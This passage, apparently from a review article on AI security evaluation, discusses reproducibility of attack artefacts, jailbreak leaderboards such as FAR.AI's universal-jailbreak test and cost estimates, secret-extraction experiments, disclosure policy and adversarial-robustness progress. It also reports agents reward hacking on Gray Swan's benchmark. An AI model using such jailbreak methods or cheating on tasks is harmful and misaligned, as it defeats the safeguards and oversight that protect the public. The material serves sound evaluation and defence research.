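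Even the highest badge does not guarantee that code will keep working. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artefacts whose results a committee had reproduced. Twelve had disappeared or lacked key parts, 23 needed hardware or software that is hard to obtain, and 19 failed to run within an hour. The other 43, or 44%, ran. This matches the percentage in the 2023 survey, but the two figures are not comparable because Mirkovic and colleagues did not try to run the 23 artefacts with special requirements. Of the 62 they could try, 69% ran.

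Ballon reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that only 23 of the artefacts needed less than ten minutes of active work, and that three which had worked during the conference's artefact evaluation were unusable four months later. In *Living Artifacts*, two of the researchers propose archiving the published version unchanged and letting others maintain a linked copy. In a benchmark of attacks, an updated attack may be stronger or weaker than the original, so researchers can confirm an old score only with the unchanged version.

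Conferences have also tightened their rules. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX made acceptance conditional on sharing artefacts or giving a convincing reason for withholding them. Authors must use a permanent archive, and a page on the code-sharing site GitHub does not count. The committee must check that the artefacts are available, but having it run the code is still optional. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found that recent policy changes coincided with a move to more stable archives, but not consistently with more sharing.

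Artefact reviewers seldom check whether code is safe for others to run. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, scanned 1,388 code artefacts from the leading conferences and judged 44.8% of the scan warnings reviewed to be relevant to security. The 2025 follow-up describes one artefact that disabled a memory protection on the user's computer without warning and never re-enabled it. Anyone who reruns attack code should therefore use an isolated machine.

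### Closed models that change without notice

Even with complete code, others cannot repeat a test if the target no longer exists. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that companies update closed models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders cannot see. A researcher who gets a different result may have made a mistake or attacked a different system.

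Papers often omit even details that were available to their authors. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They found that 53 did not identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work, and none of those 53 discussed the problem.

They then measured how much the model version matters, using models that are now old. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time against one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against the next. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

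Tests of open-weight models also need to identify the exact version used. People often quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Attacks on CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, succeeded on 18.21% of attempts without quantisation and 69.52% with a 2-bit version. The success rates for two 4-bit versions from different sources were 15.49% and 58.16%.

A judge that runs on a closed model can change as well. When Evertz and colleagues used different versions of GPT-4 to detect hateful posts, one version found 82% of them and another only 41%. If a benchmark's judge changed this much, the measured attack success rate could fall sharply while the target stayed the same.

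Researchers have three partial remedies. The easiest is to test a dated version of the model and report both the version and the date of the test. This works until the company withdraws that version. The company may also change the filters around the model without changing the version.

Another remedy is to archive every answer, as JailbreakBench does. Readers can then apply a new judge to old answers even after the model is no longer available. But the archive can't show how the model would have responded to a different attack, and readers have to trust that the answers are genuine. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also describe repeated runs with a measure of how much the results vary. Without such a measure, readers can't tell whether a changed result comes from a silent update or ordinary randomness.

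Finally, testers can run the same attack on an open-weight model, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights and repeat the test years later. But the result may be weak evidence about the closed model. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers at least partly extended their conclusions to other models without enough evidence. Testing an open-weight model is useful for checking that the attack code works as described, but a claim about a commercial product still needs a dated test of that product.

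### Public and private test items

Publishing every prompt makes a test easy to check but also gives attackers working material. Chao and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they built JailbreakBench's public archive, but argued that the archive would benefit the community overall. Other papers had withheld their prompts, and some public collections had gone offline, so researchers could not compare new attacks with old ones. Within two months, other teams, including Google's Gemini team, were using the archive, the judge's instructions and the list of harmful behaviours.

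The harm from publishing an attack depends partly on the target. A company can block a published jailbreak in its own product, but it cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Published items also become less useful as tests once developers patch their systems against them or train on them. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

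Unlike JailbreakBench, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It publishes its results, the data behind its charts, its methods and a log of changes, and it invites readers to report errors. Readers can check whether a score has changed and whether a chart matches its data, but not whether an item is really harmful, an attack was any good or the judge was right. Outsiders found the harmless requests in older jailbreak collections, and the faulty success checks reported in Chen's audit, only because the material was public.

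For attacks on current commercial models, the case for keeping the prompts private for a while is strong. For old attacks that no longer work, it is weak. Several compromises fall between full secrecy and full publication:

- **Staged release.** Testers send a working attack to the developer, wait for a fix and then publish it. Readers eventually get the evidence, but the delay gives little protection to downloaded models. Testers should save the original answers, because the published attack may no longer work on the product.
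- **A hidden test set with public examples.** Readers can judge the style and difficulty of the items from a sample, while most stay out of training data. But testing a closed model usually means sending the hidden items to its developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer. The testers can replace items regularly and publish the retired ones, which lets readers check old scores.
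- **An outside audit.** An independent group inspects the private items, reruns part of the test and publishes its findings. USENIX has a version of this for research papers: authors may put sensitive artefacts in an archive with restricted access, as long as they share everything else publicly.

An audit is the best of these for material that would remain dangerous after publication, but readers have to trust the auditor. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues tried to confirm the badges of 19 reviewed papers and succeeded for 15. For some of the other four, the committee had access to files that the public did not. An auditor's report should therefore state what the auditor saw and reran, as well as the conclusion.

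### Company reports and the STREAM standard

AI companies usually describe their own safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. These reports rarely include enough material to repeat a test, so readers depend on the description. STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what that description should contain.

The first version of STREAM has 28 items in six groups: the threat that a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, the results, a comparison such as the score of human experts, and the conclusions. A report can meet each item fully, partly or not at all. A withheld detail still earns credit if an independent party vouches for it in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test clearly.

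*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the same virology test. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for it but no scores from human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

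For its best-documented tests, the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable items at least partly, and the Claude report 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Seven items were missing from all three reports. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

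A missing detail can make a test result misleading. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not that an easier format might hide a difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

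All three researchers who made the comparison also helped to write STREAM, and all three company reports came out before the standard existed. The researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was improving, so their findings may not hold for reports in late 2026.

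STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and excludes red-teaming, but most of its items have a close equivalent for attacks:

| STREAM asks for | A report on attacks should give |
|---|---|
| The threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget |
| The exact model version and active safeguards | The same, including filters outside the model |
| An example question and answer | An example with the dangerous details removed, and the judge's verdict |
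| The grader and its agreement with humans | The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates |
| How the testers got the model's best performance | How they developed the attacks and how hard they searched |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | Attempts per goal, the counting rule and an interval |
| Results that would change the conclusion | The success rate that would have delayed the release |

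In a capability test, testers may need to switch safeguards off, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. When the safeguards are themselves the target, as they often are in an attack test, the report should give results with and without them.

STREAM's comparison with human experts applies less well to reports on attacks, which can usually compare against the result without safeguards instead. Such a report also needs two items that STREAM lacks: whether the testers designed their attacks against the safeguards, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

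## Comparing deployed models in public and holding developers to account

Companies test their own safeguards in different ways, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from their reports whose product resists attack best. Outside groups can make the comparison by running the same attacks on rival products and publishing the results by name, as HarmBench did in 2024. The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, is a detailed example.

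### How FAR.AI tests safeguards

The leaderboard measures how easily someone can get a company's flagship model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues divided the subject into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 attacker goals, 360 in total.

Half of the goals are requests for technical details that have little legitimate use, with no stated intent. Two outside experts rated each of these. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, perhaps because knowledge in those fields has more industrial uses. The other half include an openly harmful purpose, and no outside expert reviewed them.

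Each attack combines several techniques from a collection of 67, most of which FAR.AI adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so FAR.AI tested 1,000 that a program picked at random and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer picked.

Trying 1,500 attacks on 360 goals would take 540,000 conversations per model. FAR.AI avoided most of them with a three-stage filter, which it applied separately to each attack in each domain:

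1. The attack must work on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It must then work on at least 12 of 24 new goals.
3. Finally, it must work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 goals, or 75%.

FAR.AI calls an attack that passes all three stages a "universal" jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage rarely discards an attack that should pass. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of eight randomly chosen goals.

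The automated judge's errors matter more at the third stage. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so an attack that worked on every biological goal might be recorded as working on only 67% of them and fail that stage. Some attacks still pass, as the older model Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11% of real successes.

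### Results and the cost of a jailbreak

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks (of 500) | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
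| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the attacks the red-teamer chose. A newer version was not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of Grok 4.3's universal jailbreaks in biology, but as many or more in the other domains.

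The costs for Grok and Gemini are simple averages:

average cost = money spent on the random search / number of universal jailbreaks found

The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Most of the difference in average cost comes from the number of jailbreaks, but some comes from the bill for using each model. If SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, doubled its prices, the cost of a jailbreak would double even if the safeguards stayed the same.

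For Claude and GPT the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI reports a lower bound, using the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for tests with no successes. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in the whole pool are universal. An attacker drawing from that pool would need to try at least 333 attacks on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200 or more.

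Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each attack on eight goals and drops it if it fails on more than half. Each remaining attack gets 103 attempts, enough to tell fairly reliably whether it works 85% of the time or only 75%. The attacker stops at the first attack that passes. The last term raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct methods that work.

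| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The two methods give different results for Grok's weakest domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the model cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which attacks succeeded. The order of the companies is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the model's main settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

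FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" also mixes the two methods, since it compares simple averages with a modelled bound. With modelled figures throughout, the bound is 24 to 139 times the costs for Grok and Gemini in the domains where attacks succeeded.

### What a low cost proves and what a high one does not

A low attack cost is direct evidence of weak safeguards. FAR.AI has attacks that got detailed, relevant answers to at least three quarters of the goals in a domain. These attacks use known techniques, and two rival products withstood them, so better protection was possible.

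FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is based on this comparison. It requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds can reliably get practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A developer can meet it with defences that its competitors already use. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes is not necessarily secure.

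The low costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and exclude the labour of building it, so an amateur could not necessarily break Grok for $58. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help someone cause harm.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that readers should not treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This caution is reasonable, particularly in chemistry and explosives, where the experts disagreed most about the goals. But showing that a model fails a minimum standard does not require a comprehensive assessment, and FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

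A high cost is much harder to interpret. The $14,200 bound applies only to random draws from FAR.AI's pool of attacks. It is also a bound on the average, so some attackers would spend less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker would still have about a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for $5,000. FAR.AI gives the same bound for every model and domain without a success, including Grok and Gemini in biology, so the bound cannot rank them.

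The pool contains only static attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's response, because running them against every goal would have cost too much. It also held back some attacks it already had. FAR.AI ran the tests through the companies' programming interfaces and gave the models no tools, so the results do not cover agents or any different safeguards in the companies' apps.

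The 75% threshold also hides near misses. A model gets a count of zero whether the best attack against it works for 70% of goals or for none.

Other evidence confirms that the two best models can be broken. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive.

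Government auditors got similar results with slightly older systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested four major AI platforms in spring 2026. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid or building an explosive, according to Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026). This took less than 12 hours per platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

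The GAO's findings are compatible with FAR.AI's because the GAO needed only one workable plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI looked for attacks that work on most goals in a domain. The GAO also ran its tests before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The GAO's summary labels the platforms A to D without matching the letters to products, so the public knows that all four failed but not how each company's product performed.

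Time is another possible measure of difficulty. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A count of successful jailbreaks would not have shown this improvement.

The first edition of FAR.AI's leaderboard also left out open-weight models, which are the easiest to break. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to get past the safeguards on any of them. It plans to add these models once it has settled on a fair standard for them. Until then, attackers can get models with weaker safeguards than the lowest-ranked model on the leaderboard.

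### Two newer rankings

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, published its Safety Index the same day. They cover newer models than FAR.AI's July tests and measure different things.

Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks. Two of them measure how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical or biological misuse, using attacks with one message or several. Another measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task to get a good score. This is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because nobody is attacking the agent. The table shows results from November 2026, and lower is better in every column.

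| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Even at the best of these rates, an attacker who keeps trying could succeed. If every attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 49 attempts. The real number could be much higher or lower, depending on how the successes are spread over the goals.

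Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests in its Arena, which has paid participants more than $1 million since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports another $300,000 in prizes for the latest version. The contests reward people for adapting their attacks to the models they are attacking. In the most recent one, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

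The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. The harmful requests concern subjects on which nearly everyone agrees, such as child safety and weapons. Four of the index's five parts are public evaluations, and the fifth, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, tests whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques.

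FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks, by contrast, does not penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. But a combined score can hide the difference between a model that blocks nearly all attacks and annoys its users, and one that is pleasant to use and a little easier to break.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but it means the index compares whole products from some companies with bare models from others.

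All three organisations have ties to companies whose models they may rank. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop the list of risks that accompanies its index. Gray Swan and Scale AI are among the supporting partners, so the rankings are not fully independent of one another either.

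None of this shows that any of them favoured a partner. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's latest contest, and Faisal reports that prompt injections against it succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases.

The rankings agree only in part. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to misuse than Google's. Gray Swan found a gap of about fourfold for chemical misuse and twofold for biological misuse, far smaller than the gap in FAR.AI's costs. Google may have improved its safeguards between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon, but the two measures differ too much to tell whether it did.

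Gray Swan's own benchmarks also rank developers differently. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for reward hacking, while Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Grok's position varies even more. Grok 4.5 came last on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's reward-hacking runs, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a company that sells security products, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models.

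A buyer should choose the ranking that matches the intended use. Resistance to prompt injection matters most for an assistant that reads emails from strangers, while resistance to chemical misuse matters more for a chatbot open to the public. Which model came out "safest" overall would depend mostly on how the ranking weighted such risks.

### How a score could become an obligation

A public ranking can embarrass a company or influence its customers, but the company can ignore it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments buy only models that meet the Minimal Standard. A company whose model failed could then lose government contracts.

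Such a contract would need a more exact test than the standard's wording, which leaves "reliably" and "readily discoverable" open to interpretation. Fixing the threshold at 75% would not be enough, because the result also depends on which attacks the tester draws. Suppose one in 1,000 possible attacks on a model is a universal jailbreak. A random sample of 1,000 attacks would contain none about 37% of the time, so one tester might pass the model and another fail it. The contract could fix the number of attacks and specify who draws them.

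Audits are another way to hold developers to account. MLCommons links the results of its jailbreak benchmark to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems, and lists the minimum records for auditors. An auditor could then use a benchmark result as evidence that a company tests its safeguards. But unless someone also sets a required score, a company can manage its testing carefully and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

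Developers could also write a required score into their safety policies, in which they promise to take certain precautions before releasing more dangerous models. A shared benchmark would make these promises easier to check. So far, voluntary reporting has been poor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks of responsible AI, and that transparency declined in 2025.

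*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and the share of harmless requests they block.
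2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once they have.
3. Assess each major way of offering the model separately, since the safeguards may differ between them.
4. Specify how the safeguards must become stronger as the model gives more help with biological work.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates the safeguards after new findings.
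6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access comes with weaker restrictions.

The first two would make companies' results comparable. The third addresses a weakness in FAR.AI's test, which covers only programming interfaces. GovAI also proposes combining results into "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. It presents these levels as preliminary because current tests mostly ignore measures such as monitoring accounts after release.

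The US government has moved towards audits without adopting a shared test of this kind. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

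Those standards could include a test of safeguards, but a standard for internal controls might only require a company to have a testing procedure. Outsiders may also be unable to see what the government measures. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models but decided not to publish it.

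No law or government standard appears to require developers to run a particular shared benchmark of attacks. California and New York require developers of leading models to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will add evaluations by outside auditors. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing and to evaluate the models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it does not name a benchmark or set a maximum attack success rate.

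Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its June launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. In July, after access had resumed, Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test while two competitors failed. Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards in between. Even so, the episode suggests that, without a common test, a government could penalise one company for a flaw that is worse in a rival's product.

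### Obstacles for outside testers

Outside testers take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. People who look for ordinary software flaws often have a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action against those who follow its reporting rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not cover jailbreaks, since many companies' security programmes exclude them.

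Testers who find a serious jailbreak may also have nowhere to report it. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific reporting route. Both companies pay rewards for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only to accepted participants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss flaws without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

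These agreements have an obvious purpose, since a working jailbreak could help a terrorist, but they may also distort public comparisons. If the best attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remain secret, those models will look more secure than they are. The agreements may also prevent a tester from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic set up the programme after the government suspended access to the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that a company's openness depends on outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

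Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

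SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may be less willing to reply because a written record of a known risk could help somebody sue them later. They give no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason.

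Developers also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by rules they do not publish. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another had dismissed the same kind of output as "not on our roadmap". Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. No equivalent exists yet for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

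Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them on a common scale and warn every affected company at once. Researchers could publish after a limited delay. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers do not have to respond.

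The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. These figures would include attacks that no fixed test contains. Raw counts could be misleading, because popular models attract more testers, and an open developer with a good reporting channel receives more reports and so could look less secure than its competitors.

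Finally, a ranking with commercial or legal consequences gives developers a reason to tune their models to the test. FAR.AI describes its 67 techniques in general terms, but it sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. A developer could meet the Minimal Standard by training its model to resist all 67 techniques, without necessarily making it safer against unfamiliar attacks.

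Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping test items private, and FAR.AI does so by holding back some attacks and revising its standard over time. The Artificial Analysis index is more vulnerable to it because developers can train on its four public evaluations. A purchasing rule could require separate scores for published attacks and for attacks of similar difficulty that the developer had never seen. A much better score on the published attacks would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to the test.

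## Whether shared benchmarks have advanced research

RobustBench was meant to speed up research by identifying the best ideas for training robust classifiers. Whether shared benchmarks do this depends partly on whether lessons from ordinary machine learning still apply when an attacker can respond to the defence.

### The argument for a common task

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the fast progress of AI to three habits: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and setting "challenge problems", in which competitors work on the same public data and a public leaderboard ranks their entries by an agreed metric. Good ideas spread quickly because a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and see whether the score improves.

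Donoho argues that progress is slower where one of the habits is missing. In Netflix's $1 million contest to predict customers' tastes in films, the teams had the same data and scoring, but few shared their code. Medical researchers often can't share patients' records. Projects that share data and code but hold no contest have no single score for a large group of people to improve.

RobustBench has public pictures, downloadable classifiers and a ranking. But attackers change their methods when someone builds a better defence, whereas the photographs in an ordinary image-labelling contest stay the same as classifiers improve. If the test uses fixed attacks, a defence can climb the ranking by blocking only those attacks, and other researchers may then build on a weak idea because it scored well. Scores can also fall after publication, as MeanSparse's did.

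Organisers of ordinary contests can keep the test data secret, as NIST did when it scored machine translation systems for the US defence research agency DARPA. Secrecy stops competitors from memorising the answers. It is less useful for testing defences, because a real attacker can try attacks that nobody anticipated.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The best-documented case is CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to 8/255. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rise in robust accuracy from 44% to 71% in six years. Further gains appear in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The table combines these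 papers' figures with entries from RobustBench and from Talluri's copy of its ranking. All the scores are for AutoAttack.

| Year | Leading robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | The original form of adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A network with about seven times as many parameters |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Different training of the same type of network |
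| Early 2023 | 70.69% | Synthetic pictures from a better image generator |
| Later in 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | A larger network and 300 million synthetic pictures |
| 2025 | 74.97% | A vision transformer, a different type of network, with much longer training |

The share of pictures that an attack can get mislabelled has fallen from 56% to about 25%. The last row is less certain than the others because RobustBench's maintainers had not checked the score: in April 2026, their ranking had no entries newer than 2024. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points over an older record of 71.07%, but the gain over the 2024 record is 1.3 points.

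Classifiers have become more robust without becoming less accurate on unmodified pictures. Bunzel calculates that the ten most robust classifiers in the ranking label 93.65% of these pictures correctly on average, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.50%.

### Gains from data, size and method

Extra data made a large difference. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures. With real pictures alone, its robust accuracy was 56.85%. It rose to 62.63% when 10% of the training pictures were synthetic and to 73.77% when 90% were. These scores come from a PGD attack, which usually gives a robust accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. The 17-point gain may also be larger than it would be for other networks, since vision transformers need a lot of data.

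The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. Of two classifiers with the same WideResNet-70-16 design, one from 2021 scored 66.10% and one from 2023 scored 70.69%. The later one was trained on images from a better generator, though other details of its training may also have differed.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, making the network larger helped less than training it longer. Their smaller transformer scored 71.31%. A larger one trained for the same length scored 72.17%, and the smaller one trained three times as long scored 72.52%. Training the larger one five times as long raised its score to 74.97%.

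Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers with different settings to find out which choices matter most, then built a program that predicted a classifier's robust accuracy from its settings. Its predictions depended most on three settings: whether the training data included synthetic pictures, which error measure the training minimised, and how many parameters the network had. The error measure made a big difference when the training data had no synthetic pictures, but it mattered less, and network size mattered more, when they were included.

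These effects interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the 30-point rise among them. But a 2024 entry in the ranking that used no extra pictures scored 57.09%, 13 points more than the original method, so at least 13 of the 30 points did not require more data. Some of those 13 points come from larger networks. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which fixes a small network and bans extra data, most of the newer, faster methods scored between 43% and 50%. Those methods were designed to save computation, so this is not a fair test of how much new methods could add.

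Researchers have also learned to use computation better. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size and dataset size, and concluded that the network that set the early 2023 record was too large and was trained on too few images. With the same amount of training computation, they reached 71.59% with a network less than a third of the size.

### Why progress has been slow

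More computation alone would add little. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted this formula to their best results:

robust accuracy = C · (training computation)^0.01

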